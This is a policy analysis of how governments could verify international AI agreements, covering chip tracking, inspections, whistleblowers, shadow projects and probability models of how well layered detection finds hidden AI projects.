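If governments can find out whether other developers exist, it is harder to argue that somebody else will build a dangerous system anyway. Governments would have to check that OpenAI, DeepSeek and other known developers keep to the rules, and also find undeclared developers, much as nuclear inspectors in Iraq needed to find undeclared sites.

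*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats checking declared work and ruling out undeclared work as separate tasks. For declared work, inspectors check that developers used their chips as they claim. For undeclared work, they first account for all the computing power in known data centres, then make sure that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

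### Checking known data centres

A developer could keep a register of every job its chips run, and inspectors could rerun a sample of those jobs to see whether the results match. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes adding network taps, which intercept the data passing between machines. The developer and the inspectors would each rerun jobs on computers they trust and compare the results confidentially.

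AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that simpler methods would help a lot. Inspectors who worked on site, questioned staff and examined the hardware would make an unapproved training run about as hard to hide as a plane taking off in front of an air-traffic controller. That may be right for known sites, but a hidden project would have no inspectors on site.

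Inspectors would also need nearly complete accounts, because a secret project might use only a few percent of a large company's chips.

### Ways to find an undeclared project

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early catalogue, lists ten methods. Governments can use five without anyone's permission, three require access to the suspected country's sites, and two depend on special features in the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long many such methods would take to prepare if governments were determined. The table combines the two studies' findings on the methods that could reveal a hidden project.

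| Method | What might reveal a project | How a project might escape | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and inspections | Chips missing from the count | Hiding chips before the count | Under a year |
| Location tracking in chips | A chip in the wrong place | Tampering, or faking the location | 2–4 years |
| Satellites | Construction, cooling equipment, heat | Building underground, or releasing heat into water | Under a year |
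| Power monitoring | Unexplained electricity use | Building inside a power plant | Already used for other purposes |
| Customs and financial records | Unexplained imports or payments | Shell companies, locally made chips | Already used for other purposes |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff or neighbours | A small and closely watched staff | Under a year |
| Following key researchers | Experts doing secret work | Using people nobody is following | Under a year |

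### Why follow the chips?

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres, because the data centres could be small. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centres already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. Twenty sites of 5,000 chips could work together as a cluster of 100,000, and a state that wanted to cheat could easily afford this even if it made training 30 percent more expensive. Power use will also become less revealing, because chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as they did the year before. In four years, the same computing power would need less than 1 megawatt.

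A search for data centres would also turn up mostly ones used for work other than AI. Such work uses more than 80 percent of data centres' electricity, and some data centres run secret government networks that no state would open to inspectors.

Inspectors would have only a few sites to watch in chip production. Fewer than twenty factories make the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. MIRI suggests that inspectors could install cameras in the factories, count the components at each stage and check that defective ones are actually discarded.

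Production audits can't find chips that left the factory before the audits began. Millions of AI chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of where they are. Governments would have to build one from sales records, owners' declarations and inspections. A lost chip is hard to find because from a distance it looks like any other computer part.

Location tracking could help with new chips. Servers around the world would send each chip a signal and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond would put the chip within 150 kilometres of that server. But each chip identifies itself with a secret key, and someone who extracted the key could have another device answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could keep the key safe from a capable state.

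A chip that stops replying may be hidden or broken. If 2 percent of 20 million chips failed each year (an invented rate), inspectors would have 400,000 unresponsive chips to examine.

Sources disagree about how well secret sites could work together. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that the largest decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. This is good evidence against a secret network of home computers, but weaker evidence against a state with twenty well-connected halls of AI chips, since Google had trained Gemini models across several data centres by 2024. Scher and Thiergart accept that searching for buildings may work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips matter, and they would use both methods.

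### Looking for buildings and payments

Public information covers only a small part of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that in early 2025 its database of chip clusters included 10 to 20 percent of the computing power of all such clusters worldwide, and about 2 percent of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China.

Intelligence agencies can find data centres that chip tracking misses. Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026) reports that American officials believed DeepSeek had a data centre in Inner Mongolia full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably in violation of export controls, but weren't sure how it had obtained them. If they were right, intelligence agencies found the data centre after controls on the chips had failed, which is a reason not to rely on tracking alone. But the agencies had good reason to watch DeepSeek,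 one of the best-known AI companies in China, and an unknown group would attract less attention.

Customs and financial records can reveal a buyer whose imports don't match any declared data centre. They are least useful against a country that makes its own chips or a company that reports only part of what it buys.

### Relying on people

Verification through whistleblowers needs no new technology. Wasil and colleagues cite the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their reports. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million.

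Large projects are more exposed to whistleblowers than small ones. If each employee independently has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that somebody does is 5 percent with 10 employees, 39 percent with 100 and 99 percent with 1,000. Real employees are not independent, though, because one government can watch and threaten them all. The Soviet biological weapons programme had dozens of facilities, yet its first important defector came 14 years after the treaty banning such weapons took effect.

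Few people have the skills for frontier AI research. A MIRI researcher guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on new algorithms for frontier AI, algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its current rate. Governments could interview such people regularly or place auditors in the companies that employ them, much as the American nuclear regulator keeps two inspectors at every nuclear power plant.

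Tracking researchers misses talented people who are not on the list, and it raises privacy problems. It would also become less useful if AI systems did more of the research, which is one reason MIRI wants an agreement soon.

### How the proposals differ

Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin with self-reporting, inspections and security cameras while engineers develop better tools. Most of the methods in their study still needed years of research when they wrote. They assume that a cheating state might spend billions of dollars, and want verification to make cheating many times slower or more expensive.

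Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use external devices, one to intercept data between chips and the other to measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself. At present, the three that rely on people are closest to ready, but it is uncertain how well they would work, and a determined state could probably get around the technical ones.

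The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also finds workable approaches, but focuses more on which agreements governments would accept. It expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas, such as weapons. It argues that research now could make later agreements easier by reducing the cost and security risks of verification.

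Under MIRI's draft agreement for a halt, a country that refused monitoring could face sanctions and eventually the destruction of its AI infrastructure. MIRI expects governments to accept intrusive inspections if they come to believe that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The plan therefore depends heavily on a belief that most governments do not hold today.

Treaty members could not inspect an outsider such as a drug cartel. A reader of MIRI's proposal asked what would stop a cartel from buying up unused chips and hiring researchers. MIRI replied that few chips would be unused, because they would still have legal uses under monitoring, and that members would crack down on smuggling and try to keep experts from defecting. It conceded that the problem is not trivial.

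In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed "Plan A", under which AI would keep improving at a controlled pace and reach superintelligence in about 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides could audit. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. The plan's forecasters estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project with the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

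A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the underlying estimate that a well-run Chinese effort started a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That is an 80 percent range, so 1.5 percent is near the pessimistic end. The central estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that somebody detects the project.

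The 1.5 million hidden chips are three times the upper end of a MIRI researcher's guess at how many would escape monitoring, but Plan A starts later, when the world has many more chips. Divided among projects as before, they would be enough for ten projects with 150,000 each. Plan A can tolerate that many hidden chips only because the legal developers would stay far ahead. Under a halt, the legal developers would stop advancing, so a much smaller project could eventually overtake them.

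Plan A's growing stock of legal chips creates a different danger. *Additional research for Plan A* cites Tom Davidson's criticism that this "dry tinder" could quickly fuel an intense race if the agreement broke down. One alternative is to restrict chip supply more and algorithms less.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), written by researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere, explores ways to turn broad goals into specific claims that another country can check through oversight, technical proofs or the infrastructure itself. This approach suits known developers better than undeclared ones, who make no claims to check. Shih and colleagues say the methods vary in maturity and still need research, testing and discussion with governments and industry.

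NIPP (2026), an American security-policy institute, doubts the whole approach. It says treating AI like weapons that treaties can count and cap is a category error, because AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over the inputs to it. But most of the proposals would count two of the inputs it names, computing power and chip factories. NIPP's political objection, that China benefits from slowing others down while it catches up, is harder to answer. Astral Codex Ten also expects China to welcome an enforced tie because it is behind, but sees this as a reason an agreement is possible.

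### Research that needs few chips

Chip tracking is much less useful if someone can make a decisive discovery on a few machines. MIRI's draft agreement would require developers to report any training run above $10^{22}$ operations, along with its code. Inspectors would check that the code used only approved techniques. This would prevent a secret project from testing new methods at large scale on monitored chips, but the project could still use unmonitored chips or run smaller experiments.

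A commenter on *AI 2040* expects researchers to find an algorithm that could make AI superhuman on modest hardware. To delay this, the commenter would restrict publishing and teaching advanced AI methods, as governments already do for some radar and nuclear technology. Another commenter replies that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. That fits the earlier finding that the biggest measured gains were much smaller in small training runs, but past gains can't rule out a rare discovery of a different kind.

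Plan A tries to slow the development of algorithms, but it would also make research much more open. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the data centres that train frontier models would have to publish their designs and training methods. Outsiders could then spot dangerous practices more easily, but a hidden project could read the same publications. One of the plan's authors acknowledges that algorithms, unlike chips, spread to secret projects, which is why the plan relies more on additional chips than on better algorithms.

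If American and Chinese researchers worked in each other's laboratories and found an extremely efficient algorithm, both governments would know about it, but as one commenter points out, each could then run it in secret. An agreement not to use it would survive only if both governments were afraid to use it even when nobody was watching.

### Should inspectors run a secret project's double?

After a halt lasting years, governments might have little idea what a hidden project could achieve. MIRI discusses a proposal for international authorities to run a closely supervised "shadow" project, using only as many chips as they think a hidden project might have. The MIRI researcher sometimes sees this as chasing "a ghost off of a cliff", and sometimes as similar to hiring hackers to test a computer system's defences.

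A shadow project would help estimate what a hidden project could do, but not whether one exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project of the chosen size has either a 10 or a 60 percent chance of making a dangerous breakthrough, and the two seem equally likely. A hidden project then has a 35 percent chance overall. If the shadow project fails, that chance falls only to 25 percent. If it succeeds, the chance rises to 53 percent, but the authorities now have a dangerous system themselves.

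The authorities would also have to decide how large to make the shadow project. At 500,000 H100-equivalents, the top of the MIRI researcher's range, it would have more than three times the computing power needed to repeat Grok 4's training in 100 days. The researcher notes that if supervision could make such work safe, the world would probably not need a halt. A smaller project, or one that studied only efficiency and stopped before building a capable system, would be safer but would reveal less about what a reckless rival might achieve.

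### How much could several layers help?

The effect of verification depends on how many projects each method finds and on whether different methods miss the same ones. Nobody has measured either, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose the number of hidden projects follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of one, and each layer of verification independently finds 30 percent of them. A project then has a 70 percent chance of escaping each layer, and the chance that none remains hidden after $L$ layers is

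$$e^{-0.7^L}$$

| Independent layers | Expected projects still hidden | Chance that none is still hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 61% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 71% |
| 6 | 0.12 | 89% |

If all six layers miss the same projects, they are no better than one, and the chance that no project remains hidden is only about 50 percent. Partial overlap also makes the layers less effective. Suppose half of all projects are careless and half are careful, and each layer finds 60 percent of the careless ones but none of the careful ones. Each layer then finds 30 percent overall, but six of them leave 0.50 projects hidden on average, about as many as two independent layers would.

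The layers that Baker and colleagues propose may overlap in this way, because a small, loyal team could escape whistleblower programmes, interviews and human intelligence for the same reason. The network taps and power sensors monitor chips whose location inspectors already know, so they would do little to help find an undeclared data centre. If only the three layers that rely on people could find hidden projects, the chance that none remained would be at most 71 percent in this example.

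Finding projects also takes time. If each layer takes a year to find 30 percent of hidden projects, six independent layers would still leave an average of 0.34 projects hidden after six months. A breakout that needed less than six months could succeed before those layers found it.

Verification could strongly affect the decision to hold back. In the earlier fishing example, stopping was worthwhile only if the expected number of hidden fleets was below 0.51. If that number started at one, two independent layers of verification would lower it to 0.49. Six layers that all missed the same fleets would lower it only to 0.70, which is still too high.

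The difference is also large for an AI developer that believes any active project is certain to ruin everyone. If it expects one hidden project, stopping achieves 37 percent of what it would if there were none. Six independent layers of verification would raise this to 89 percent if governments shut down the projects they found. If each project has only an 18 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the same layers would raise the figure from 83 to 98 percent. Finding hidden projects would still prevent harm, but it would change the case for stopping much less.

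### What finding a project reveals about the others

If the number of hidden projects follows a Poisson distribution with a known average, finding one gives no information about how many others remain, because the counts of found and missed projects are independent. In practice, governments are unsure of the average, so every discovery is evidence about it.

Suppose the average number of hidden projects is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3, and a search finds each project with probability one half. Before the search, governments expect 1.75.

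| Projects found | Chance that the average is 3 | Expected projects still hidden | Chance that none is still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 0.53 | 66% |
| 1 | 63% | 1.04 | 43% |
| 2 | 91% | 1.39 | 27% |

An empty search reduces the expected number of hidden projects from 1.75 to 0.53. Finding one reduces it only to 1.04, because the discovery makes it more likely that secret projects are common. Governments that find and close a project may therefore have good reason to worry more about undiscovered projects than if they had found nothing.

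An inspection that finds a hidden project removes a danger, but it may also persuade nervous treaty members that cheating is widespread. How much risk remains depends partly on how the project was supplied. If it relied on a supplier that nobody else used, closing the project might remove most of the remaining risk. If it bought chips from a large smuggling network, inspectors should expect other buyers.

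### False alarms and empty searches

More layers also produce more false alarms. Suppose each of six independent layers has a 30 percent chance of detecting a real project and a 5 percent chance a year of wrongly accusing an honest country.

| When governments act | Real projects caught | Honest country wrongly accused in a year | Chance that no project escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one alarm | 88% | 26% | 89% |
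| After two alarms from different layers | 58% | 3% | 66% |

Waiting for a second alarm protects honest countries but lets far more real projects escape. A better rule would match the response to the evidence. One alarm could lead to an inspection, and governments could impose penalties only if the inspection confirmed the alarm. But countries that have done nothing wrong would also have to let inspectors in, and they may refuse for the security reasons that have blocked other treaties.

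False alarms are a particular problem when inspectors screen many sites for something rare. Suppose one of the roughly 500 data centres with more than 10 megawatts contains a secret AI project. A test that detects the project 90 percent of the time and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other sites would produce about 25 false alarms, so a flagged site would have only a 3 or 4 percent chance of containing the project. If an independent, equally accurate test also flagged the site, the chance would rise to 39 percent.

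An empty search is reassuring only if the search was likely to find projects that existed. Suppose we expect one hidden project on average, and a search is equally likely to be a poor one that finds 10 percent of projects or a good one that finds 90 percent. If it finds nothing, the chance that it was the poor search rises from 50 to 69 percent. The expected number of hidden projects then falls from 1 to 0.65, whereas it would fall to 0.5 if we knew the search found half of them.

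A search that finds nothing also reveals little about projects outside its scope. A search for large clusters could miss a group running a stolen model on a few dozen chips, and a search of data centres could miss chips in storage that a state plans to use later. Finding nothing now also doesn't rule out a government starting a project next month.

Governments could learn how good their search is by testing it. Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which one team plans how to hide a data centre or training run and another works out how to catch it. In a more demanding test, governments could hide small practice sites from the inspectors and count how many they find. If inspectors found nine out of ten, a search that found nothing would be much stronger evidence than it is now that there was no hidden project, though only for projects that hid in ways the testers had thought of. IFP,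 an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures. The two governments could run such tests together before either had to rely on the results of a real search.
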